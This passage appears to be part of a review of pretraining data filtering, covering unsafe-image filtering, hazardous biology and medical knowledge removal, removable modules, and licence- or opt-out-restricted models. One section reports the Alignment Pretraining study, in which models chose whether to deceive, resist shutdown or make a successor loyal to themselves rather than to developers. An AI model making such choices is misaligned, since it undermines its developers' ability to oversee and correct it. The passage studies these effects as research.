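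Filtering reduced unsafe output by only about a fifth compared with training on the original collection. Even when Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that four classifiers all judged safe, 13.6% of the output was unsafe. Few unsafe images remained in the training data, so they conclude that the model assembles unsafe scenes from individually harmless elements. Results were nearly the same for a larger model with 3.6 billion parameters, whose output was 16.3% unsafe after training with no unsafe images and 19.7% unsafe after training with the original share. The exact percentages depend on the classifier, but the filtered model had the lowest rate under all four.

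With harmless prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever the training data, so filtering mainly protects against people trying to get unsafe images. Fine-tuning on a small set of entirely safe pictures removed some of that protection, raising the filtered model's unsafe output from 16.6% to 25.3%. The filtered model was still safer than the other models, unlike Maini and colleagues' filtered language model.

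### Removing or adding stories about misbehaving AI

Much writing about AI, from research papers to science fiction, describes systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model might learn from this that an AI assistant is supposed to behave that way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, the researchers removed most text about AI, which made up 9.3% of the main pretraining collection, and repeated other documents to replace it. For two others, they kept everything and added about 1% synthetic text, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

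They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. Some scenarios were on topics from the synthetic text, while others came from textbooks that the team had not used to write it:

| Training text | Bad choices, same topics as synthetic text | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
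| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples to unfiltered text helped far more. Doing both gave about the same result as adding the examples alone. The benefit also lasted through post-training. When the team told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on unfiltered text alone.

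The team also found that, after post-training, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered one, which is similar to the 4chan result. Training on descriptions of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove later.

Filtering reduced capability less than adding good examples did. The average score on seven tests was 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one and 45% for the one trained with good examples throughout. Tice and colleagues describe the loss from adding examples as minimal, but that model scored 11 points lower on both ARC-Easy and PIQA, which is a lot for a 1% change in the data. Some of this may be due to chance or a different order of documents, since they trained each model only once. Adding the examples only at the end of training reduced the loss to about 2 points and kept most of the benefit.

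The study tested small models on multiple-choice questions, so the results may not predict how a more capable system would act during a long task. It also did not measure how much knowledge of AI the filtered model retained, which would matter to anyone who wanted help with AI research.

### When removal works better than correction

Removal works best for content that a model cannot reconstruct from harmless material. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, models produced more nudity and sexual content when their training images contained more of it, but the experiment found no such relationship for hate or self-harm. A model probably needs examples to draw a naked body accurately, but it can show one person humiliating another by combining ordinary figures and expressions. Detailed technical knowledge is also hard to reconstruct, so it is a better target for filtering than rudeness. Developers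 can still add refusal training after filtering.

Keeping the material and correcting the model works better than filtering when the model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it, as with insults, manipulation and harmful requests. In these cases a strict filter removes the examples that would help the model tell bad behaviour from good, along with a lot of harmless writing by minorities. The model can learn the difference from rewritten text or good examples with less risk of imitating the bad behaviour, but the developer has to pay for the synthetic text. Maini and colleagues generated about 100 billion tokens of it.

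Removal is also more attractive if a developer plans to release a model without safety training, because toxic training text makes such a model behave worse. The choice is harder for open-weight models that already have safety training, because anyone can fine-tune them and filtering did not reliably protect language or image models from the effects of even harmless fine-tuning. For these models, the best-supported approach is to filter out concrete material, such as sexual images, and to add refusals and explained examples during pretraining.

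Developers already combine removal and correction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the language model's developers filtered sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text. They then trained a separate version of the model for safety and used it as one of two teachers for the final model. The other teacher taught general capabilities.

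## Controlled tests of removing hazardous knowledge

Developers who filter out hazardous knowledge are trying to remove detailed technical facts, such as how particular viruses behave in the laboratory. In controlled tests, models have lost little or no general ability when a narrow hazardous subject was removed. The losses appear in neighbouring subjects and in legitimate work on the removed subject, and the tests on language models measure them poorly.

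### A filter for weapons-related biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained the largest models in these tests, with 6.9 billion parameters. They built their filter from about 15,000 research papers that experts had selected as relevant to biological threats. A language model extracted technical terms from each paper and checked whether each term was relevant by itself. The team dropped terms that were much more typical of ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. The list is still broad, and a random sample includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

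The list flags any document with two or more of these terms. More than half of the flagged documents are harmless, so the team built an optional second stage in which a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checks each one and restores those it classifies as harmless.

Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion (the main stage) were web pages, and the last 50 billion (the cooldown) mixed web pages with research papers, Wikipedia articles and practice questions. Filtering with the list alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the cooldown. The team repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

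The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to weapons work. Some of the questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. That left 868. They also ran a harder version that doesn't show the model the list of options and checks which one it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

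| Filter | Hazard questions | Hazard questions, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 55.8% | 47.1% |
| List alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 55.9% | 47.3% |
| List alone, then both stages in the cooldown | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 55.8% | 54.1% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 55.4% | 51.8% |

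The filtered models score about as well as guessing when the answer options are hidden. When the options are visible, they keep 50% to 58% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, though part of this remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

General ability barely changed. The largest fall was 1.7 points on MMLU, in the model filtered with the list alone, and the version that used the classifier in the cooldown lost only 0.1. Even the 1.7-point fall may be mostly noise. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model scores 45.7% on MMLU and 51.9% on LAMBADA, so its score on the same test varies by up to 5 points. Because of this variation, the filtered models' lead on LAMBADA isn't evidence that filtering improves reading.

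An overall MMLU score could hide a loss of biology knowledge, because biology is a small part of the test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore scored the 53 of 57 subjects that don't cover biology separately from high school and college biology. They found no notable drop in either group. The biology result is more surprising, because the list removes a lot of harmless biology. The model probably still learns basic facts because they appear on many pages that don't contain two of the listed terms. In the version with the best MMLU score, the team also filled the gaps in the cooldown data with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, so the model was still trained on plenty of science.

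The team left two MMLU subjects, virology and medical genetics, out of both scores because they overlap too much with the hazard questions. That makes sense for judging whether the filter works, but these are the subjects in which a vaccine researcher would notice a loss. The study therefore shows that students and general users lose little, and provides much less evidence about specialists.

The models were also weak for their size. The unfiltered one scored 53% on the full set of hazard questions, compared with 67% for OLMo 2 7B and 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, two open-weight models trained on far more text. A stronger model has more specialist knowledge, both hazardous and useful, that filtering could remove.

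O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology documents to the training data, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised scores on the hazard questions. The team suspects that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Anthropic's test of a wider filter

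Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. Their filter targeted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents.

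The filter cut accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. They found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, maths, MMLU as a whole, or MMLU's chemistry and biology questions.

The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing on the hazardous questions, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. The unintended loss of capability also depends on how strict the filter is. Chen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, and the stricter ones mainly lowered performance in chemistry and biology. Their headline result comes from one threshold they selected from this range, so it may be slightly better than a developer would get by choosing a threshold in advance.

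A more accurate classifier did not always make a better filter. Of the six methods tested for recognising hazardous documents, the most accurate was giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of what to flag, but Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining collection. The researchers used a much smaller fine-tuned model instead. When they added a second check based on the written description, the filtered model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. The researchers think this may be because they measured accuracy on documents written by language models, which differ from real web pages.

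### Removing tokens instead of documents

Both of these filters drop whole documents, even when only a few words are relevant, as when an article about hydroponic farming mentions food poisoning once. Rathi and Radford measured how medical text, which they set out to remove, was spread across documents. Only about 23% of the documents in their collection had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering with this classifier therefore discards about as much non-medical text as medical text, and leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps.

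The researchers first labeled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. They marked tokens that strongly activated medical features, along with related tokens next to them. Running the autoencoder on the whole collection would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier with 224 million parameters.

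They then tried two ways of filtering the marked tokens. With masking, the model still reads a medical token as context but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest, token removal slowed the learning of medicine about 7,000-fold, while document filtering slowed it only about 30-fold. The 7,000-fold figure is approximate because it depends on extending the trend to models smaller than any they trained. Under the usual rule for dividing compute between model size and text, their largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as their smallest, so a 7,000-fold slowdown would put the filtered model level with an unfiltered one below that range.

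The slowdown is also calculated from loss on medical text, which overstates masking's effect because masking directly reduces the model's training in predicting medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore tested the models on questions too. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their written answers to common health questions were often nonsense. One answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism, and others used the temperature outside to distinguish a cold from Covid.

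Token filtering did little harm to other subjects, with only a slight drop in biology, the subject closest to medicine. Document filtering preserved those subjects about as well but removed much less medical ability. In a separate test that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. The most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

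These results depend on accurate labels and on filtering from early in training. Deliberately increasing the number of mislabelled tokens even slightly made the filter much less effective. Starting to filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times weaker. A developer therefore can't save much effort by filtering only the cooldown.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford also checked whether filtering out knowledge makes a model harder to correct, as filtering out toxic text can. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones.

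The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and refused hardly any ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Masking gave results close to those of the unfiltered model.

Rathi and Radford think token removal helps because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Judging whether a sentence is insulting is harder, since insults mostly consist of familiar words. As their explanation implies, they found that models trained with token filtering were worse than the unfiltered model at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A developer could probably train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse only some kinds.

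Developers still need refusal training after filtering, because someone with enough determination can restore the removed knowledge or supply it from outside the model.

### Viral proteins as a clean test

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests filtering on models that learn from proteins instead of text. Protein databases record which organism each protein comes from, so researchers can remove a subject with far fewer labelling mistakes than in text, where filters have to estimate what each passage is about.

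A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters, much as a text model predicts words. In the process it learns which sequences are likely to work. Scientists use such models to predict how mutations will change a protein.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and any closely similar proteins from other organisms. A narrower filter removed only viral proteins. Others removed only proteins from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, or only those from viruses that infect humans.

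Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats at any model size, and sometimes lowered it. On viral proteins, filtering raised the loss of the 650-million-parameter models by about 0.4 nats, roughly 50 times the largest change on non-viral proteins. None of the text experiments separated the intended effect from the side effects as cleanly.

The team also tested how well the models rank mutations by their effect, compared with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins lowered the average score on viral mutations by 0.124. The effect is easiest to see in how much the models improved with size:

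| Training data | Gain on viral mutations, 8 million to 3 billion parameters | Gain on other mutations |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| Viral proteins removed | +0.071 | +0.231 |

The filtered models gained about a third as much on viral proteins and just as much on everything else. They also became worse at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds, by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model. That model became slightly better at this on non-viral proteins.

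### What the protein filter costs virologists

This filter has almost no effect on most biologists' work. Nearly all of the lost capability affects virologists, because the filter removes proteins based on where they come from, not what someone might do with them. Predicting the effects of mutations can help researchers design vaccines or anticipate drug resistance, so a model that ranks viral mutations badly is also less useful for that work.

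Most of the loss also comes from one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. On mutations in retroviral proteins, the largest model's score fell by 0.342, while for the other families the team could not be confident of any loss. One likely reason is that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses and so had the most to lose. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because there were only six sets of retrovirus measurements, but the result suggests that filtering hurts performance most on the viruses where the model would have been most useful, whether or not they are the most dangerous.

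A narrower filter can avoid some of this loss. The two broadest filters also remove the proteins of viruses that infect only bacteria. These viruses pose little direct danger to people, and some researchers hope to use them to treat infections. A filter limited to viruses that infect humans keeps their proteins in the training data, but the team did not test its narrower filters on models with 3 billion parameters, where the effects of filtering are largest.

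Developers of biology models have already accepted capability losses of this kind. As Maiwald and colleagues note, the developers of ESM3-open, an open-weight protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins from its training data. The exclusion substantially worsened the model's predictions for viral mutations but barely affected its other predictions. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out only viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so they could keep viruses that infect bacteria.

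### Whether filtering weakens as models grow

So far, the evidence suggests that filtering still works as models grow, although Mohri and colleagues' results with shuffled web pages suggested that a filter might work in a small experiment and fail in a large model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering set larger models back further, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for viral proteins. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that as language models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

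In the protein study, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew because the unfiltered ones improved faster, but the filtered ones improved too. Public safety depends on what the filtered model can do, and a developer who looks only at the gap could conclude that the filter is getting stronger even as the model becomes more capable in the removed subject.

The trend may also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. The leading commercial models are far larger than any model in these experiments, and nobody has published a matched comparison at that scale. The results are good evidence that filtering keeps working between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, but weaker evidence about larger models.

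### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering gives every user the same model, including vaccine researchers who need the removed knowledge. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for trusted users, but would have to pay for another training run. Offering models with five different combinations of permitted subjects would require five runs.

Another approach is to let the model learn the hazardous subject but keep that knowledge in parameters that the developer can delete. Shilov and colleagues developed one version of this method, and Roland and colleagues extended it to several subjects at once. They add a small block of extra parameters, called a module, to each layer of the model for each hazardous subject. Training then works as follows:

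- When the model reads ordinary text, the main parameters learn from it. Some of the time, the training program also switches on a random module, so that the main parameters learn to work with or without it.
- When the model reads text about virology, the virology module always learns from it, but the main parameters learn from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
- When the model is in use, the developer switches on only the modules that a particular user may have.

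Letting a larger share of the hazardous text reach the main parameters makes the full model better at virology, but also leaves more virology knowledge in the model when the developer switches off the module.

Roland and colleagues tested the method on a model with 800 million parameters. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. On general text, the model did nearly as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. On the four subjects, it came close to models trained on separately filtered data, in both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it lost.

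They give more exact costs for a smaller experiment with children's stories, where the "hazardous" subjects were topics such as alien encounters. Measured in effective compute, with the unrestricted model at 100%, the results were:

| Method | Ordinary stories | Permitted topics | Example of a removed topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 96% | 96% | 65% |
| One model with modules | 94% | 95% | 61% |

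By this measure, the compute penalty on ordinary stories is 6% for modules and 4% for filtering. When the team divided a fifth of the training text into between 4 and 20 removable topics, the penalty for modules rose to about 12%. This is larger than the penalty for filtering, but a developer who wants to offer five combinations of subjects can train one model with modules instead of five filtered models. The removed topics still look only partly forgotten because children's stories are so similar that a model can predict one about deadlines fairly well without having read any on that topic.

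Modules also work better than filtering when labels are incomplete. When Roland and colleagues labelled only part of the hazardous text, their method removed far more knowledge of the subject than filtering did. This could matter a lot in practice because no classifier finds every relevant passage. Rathi and Radford suggest that modules do better because a model trained with them can in principle learn to sort the unlabelled passages itself.

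The benefit depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. The laboratory then loses little capability, but the company has to check who its users are. A developer that publishes the parameters has to delete the module first, because anyone who downloads the model could otherwise switch it on. Users of open-weight models therefore lose the virology knowledge entirely, as they would with filtering.

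### Subjects that resist a clean cut

All these methods sort text by subject, which works when the hazardous material has its own vocabulary, but much less well when the same passage is useful for both harm and protection. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues give attack and defence in cybersecurity as an example, and treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit one without damaging the other.

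Network administrators use notices about software flaws to learn what to repair, but attackers can use the same notices to learn where to look. A filter that removes these notices makes the model worse at both defense and attack, while a filter that keeps them removes little that an attacker would want. Filtering individual tokens doesn't solve this, because the same tokens are often both useful and dangerous.

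Roland and colleagues trained the cybersecurity module in their experiment on research papers about cybersecurity in general, so switching it off removes knowledge of both attack and defence. The experiment shows that a model can keep cybersecurity separate from other subjects, but not that it can keep hacking separate from protection against hacking. They also measured how well the model predicts such papers, not how well it finds flaws in real programs.

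Hacking ability is harder to remove by filtering, because a model that understands code well may be able to work out how a program fails without having read anything about hacking. Casper and colleagues ask more generally whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. If they can, a developer who wanted to prevent hacking through filtering alone would also have to weaken the model's programming. Few companies would accept that, because programming is one of the main things customers pay for.

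Narrower filters would do less damage to useful abilities, but they may not work. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can durably limit what a model knows, but filtering out a niche topic within a field does not. One likely reason is that the rest of the field contains enough related information for the model to fill the gap. A developer may therefore have to remove much more than the dangerous part of a subject to have any lasting effect, which would make the model less useful to legitimate users.

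Results also depend on the details of the filter. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), but Casper and colleagues cite a test in which the filter was ineffective. They add that developers seldom disclose how much text they removed or how much compute they used for filtering, so outsiders can't easily tell whether filtering failed because of the subject or because of the filter.

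Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but they consider it the safer option while other safeguards remain unreliable. They suggest that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users. For cybersecurity, that would let defenders keep the abilities they need, but the developer would have to decide which customers are defenders. Many small companies and independent researchers who find and report flaws might struggle to prove that they qualify.

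## Finished models built under data restrictions

Several companies and research groups have released models trained under data restrictions. These models are mostly larger than those in the controlled tests and were trained for longer, so they can reveal problems that a small experiment would miss, such as the effect of training on the same text a dozen times. Many have also been through post-training, which strongly affects how useful a model is in practice.

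Hardly any of them has an otherwise identical model trained without restrictions, though, so developers compare them with other organisations' models, which differ in computing budget, post-training, age and the skill of the team. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe the Swiss model Apertus, whose developers honoured opt-outs. They tested their training method on the same text as OLMo 2, an American model whose developers publish all their data. In a short run, their 7-billion-parameter version reached OLMo 2's loss with 30% fewer tokens. An efficiency gain of that size could hide any capability a team lost by removing 8% of its English text to honour opt-outs.

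### Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues trained two models, both named Comma, on openly licensed text from the Common Pile. Each has 7 billion parameters; one was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The team knew of no other model of the same size trained on as many tokens of openly licensed data, so they compared Comma with models from 2023 and 2024 that had the same size and token count but were trained on unrestricted data.

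| Model | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests | Average without coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 30.2 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 27.3 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 40.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 27.6 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
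| Comma | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 trillion | 28.2 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 18.2 | 51.6 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 43.1 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 94.5 | 71.3 | 69.1 |

The HumanEval column gives the share of programming problems that a model solved at least once in ten attempts.

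Averaged over all 11 tests, Comma is about level with its rivals, beating Llama 2 and coming close to DeepSeek LLM. But two of the tests measure coding, and open licences cover code unusually well. Without those two, the smaller Comma run is about a point behind Llama 1, MPT and OpenLLaMA, and the larger one is 1.5 points behind Llama 2. An unrestricted developer could use the same openly licensed code, so the average without coding is a better guide to how much capability the licence restriction takes away.

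The weakness in everyday knowledge persists at this scale. Comma trails its rivals by 9 to 15 points on HellaSwag, while the gap with FineWeb in the small matched comparison was 8.3 points. Doubling the training raised Comma's HellaSwag score by only 1.8 points, so extra passes over papers and patents evidently do little to make up for the missing blogs and hobby pages.

At the end of training, the Comma team averaged the parameters of ten saved versions of the model, as Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 had advised. The older models in the comparison may not have used this technique. It raised the smaller run's average score from 53.6 to 54.7. Without it, the model would have scored below MPT and OpenLLaMA and only just above Llama 1. The gain from this one technique was about as large as the difference the comparison is supposed to measure.

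Kandpal and colleagues also trained two more 1-trillion-token models with different settings. Before they averaged saved versions of each model, the three models' overall scores were between 53.5 and 53.8, but their scores on ARC's harder questions ranged from 45.2 to 50.8. The overall score is therefore fairly stable, but a gap of a few points on one test may not be meaningful.

### What happened when the open text ran short

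Kandpal and colleagues repeated the best sources about six times for the 1-trillion-token model. For the 2-trillion-token model, they ran through roughly the same mixture twice, which meant up to 16 passes over some sources, well past the roughly four that Muennighoff and colleagues found almost as good as fresh text.

The longer run still raised the average by 2.7 points, about the same as the difference between Llama 1 and Llama 2, which were also trained on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens (though Meta changed other things too). MMLU rose by 7.4 points and HumanEval by 7.7, but the score on the harder ARC questions fell by 7, and some of that drop is probably noise.

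The developers chose this much repetition because they preferred to train on good text many times rather than on all the patents once. The shorter run used only a quarter of the available patents, and the longer run about half. The developers think a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would have done better, so the result is closer to a lower limit than to the best achievable with this text.

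### How much of Qwen3's lead comes from the licence rule

Kandpal and colleagues included Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to show what current practice could achieve. It beats the larger Comma model by 13.9 points on average. They warn that the comparison isn't reliable because Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 18 times as many tokens.

Llama 2 helps separate the effect of the licence restriction from that of the training budget, because it had the same budget as Comma, 2 trillion tokens, but no licence restriction. Its average is 15.5 points below Qwen3's, a slightly larger gap than Comma's. At that budget, then, lifting the licence restriction would not have brought Comma noticeably closer to Qwen3's average.

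The licence rule matters more on some tests than on others. MMLU and the two coding tests account for about two thirds of Qwen3's total lead over Comma, but Comma beats Llama 2 on all three, so Qwen3's lead on them must come mainly from its bigger budget and from later improvements in data and training. On HellaSwag, Comma trails Qwen3 by 12.6 points and trails Llama 2, which had the same budget as Comma, by 11.8. Budget therefore explains little of that gap, and the likely cause is that Comma's training data lacks some kinds of text.

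However, the licence rule also limits how much data a developer can train on. Matching Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would take 78 passes over the cleaned Common Pile. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, repeating a collection can never make it worth more than about 16.4 times its size in new text. For the Common Pile, that limit is around 7.5 trillion tokens, so even on this optimistic estimate a developer restricted to it would have only about a fifth of the data that Alibaba used. Such a developer could not close the whole gap by spending more, unless they found more open text or made their own.

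Few other finished models offer evidence about strict licensing. Pleias, the French company that compiled Common Corpus, has released models trained on openly licensed text, but they have at most a few billion parameters. The first GPT-NL model was trained on the Dutch project's public corpus and text that publishers supplied by agreement. According to van Oort and colleagues, the public corpus contains 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English and 232 billion of code. Their paper covers the data rather than the model's performance. Test scores for GPT-NL would be especially useful because they could show how much a model gains when publishers agree to supply text.

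### Apertus, a model that honours opt-outs

Apertus is a much larger project. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. About 40% of the text is not in English.

The model's developers listed the million English and the million non-English websites that supplied the most text, and downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they deleted its pages from every year since 2013. They kept pages from sites whose robots.txt file they could not retrieve. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

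Besides honoring opt-outs, Apertus's developers used only permissively licensed code, replaced details such as email addresses with markers, and removed the most toxic 5% of ordinary web pages in nine languages. To keep Apertus from memorizing whole passages, they also used a training method called the Goldfish objective, which skips some tokens when it adjusts the model. Apertus could not recite book passages even after training on them 128 times. Any of these measures could have caused a loss of capability, so the results can't isolate the effect of opt-outs.

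The team tested the models before post-training:

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of six language tests | Average of seven knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 61.6 | 59.8 | 79.8 | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 60.0 | 80.1 | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 60.5 | 60.4 | 80.9 | 64.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.9 | 60.1 | 78.7 | 64.4 | 58.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 65.2 | 64.0 | 81.9 | 67.5 | 58.9 |
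| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 56.5 | 82.3 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.9 | 66.7 | 82.1 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.3 | 67.5 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.5 |

(Kandpal and colleagues scored some of these tests differently, so the numbers are not comparable with Comma's.)

The fairest comparison is between Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, because both were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Apertus is ahead on both averages, but these include multilingual tests and one about Switzerland, which favour it. On tests in English, Apertus is 1.8 points behind on MMLU and almost level on HellaSwag and PIQA, although a much smaller share of its training data was in English. This supports Fan and colleagues' finding that honouring opt-outs barely lowers scores on general benchmarks, with a model five times the size of theirs and 150 times the training data. The test suite includes no specialist medical benchmark,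 so it doesn't show whether the loss they found in medicine persists.

### Why the larger Apertus model fell behind

Apertus 70B scores 10.7 points below Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU and also trails OLMo 2 32B, which has less than half as many parameters. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised Apertus's MMLU score by only 3.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Llama 3.1.

The larger Apertus model scored 2 points lower than the smaller one on ARC's school science questions, and slightly lower on questions about Switzerland. Missing publishers cannot explain these results, because both models were trained on much the same text. Large models may lose more when publishers opt out, since they can remember more of the specialist detail that publishers supply, but that would mostly cause a shortfall in specialist facts.

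A fault in training is more likely. Models usually improve noticeably during the cooldown, when the learning rate falls, but the 70-billion-parameter model did not. The team mainly suspects that it set the learning rate too low, and its schedule left no time to test alternatives.

Post-training widened the gap. On a set of maths and coding tests, the finished 70-billion-parameter Apertus model averaged 54.4, compared with 74.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. SmolLM3, with only 3 billion parameters, scored 58.5. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the rival models had been through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on tasks, and Apertus had not. The team had also removed post-training data with unsuitable licences, which may also have lowered the scores.

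Apertus is further behind the open-weight models of 2026, but probably not because of opt-outs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are used for any one token, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the usual $6ND$ rule, counting only the parameters in use, Beam's pretraining took about half as much compute as that of Apertus 70B. Its developers then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 high-end Nvidia chips, and they report that the model was still improving at the end. Comparing the two models would mostly measure another year of progress in model design and post-training.

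### Hazard filtering in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are among the best-known releases with filtered pretraining data, but OpenAI has not released an unfiltered version for comparison.

Test scores for these models are easy to misread. In Hernández-Cano and colleagues' tests of pretrained models, gpt-oss-20b scored 56.6% on MMLU and 41.5% on HellaSwag, below Apertus 8B on both. The scores are probably low because OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to reason before answering, whereas the tests measured which answer each model gave the highest probability, without letting it reason first. The biology filter is very unlikely to be the cause, since HellaSwag is about everyday scenes.

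### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best evidence from a model close to the frontier comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the larger Apertus model. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as its most capable open-weight model of that size.

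In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) summarises Moonshot's account of how it limited the model's hacking ability. Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training, although the company had not set out to teach it this. It traced the improvement to security tasks in reinforcement learning and security material in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised text. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

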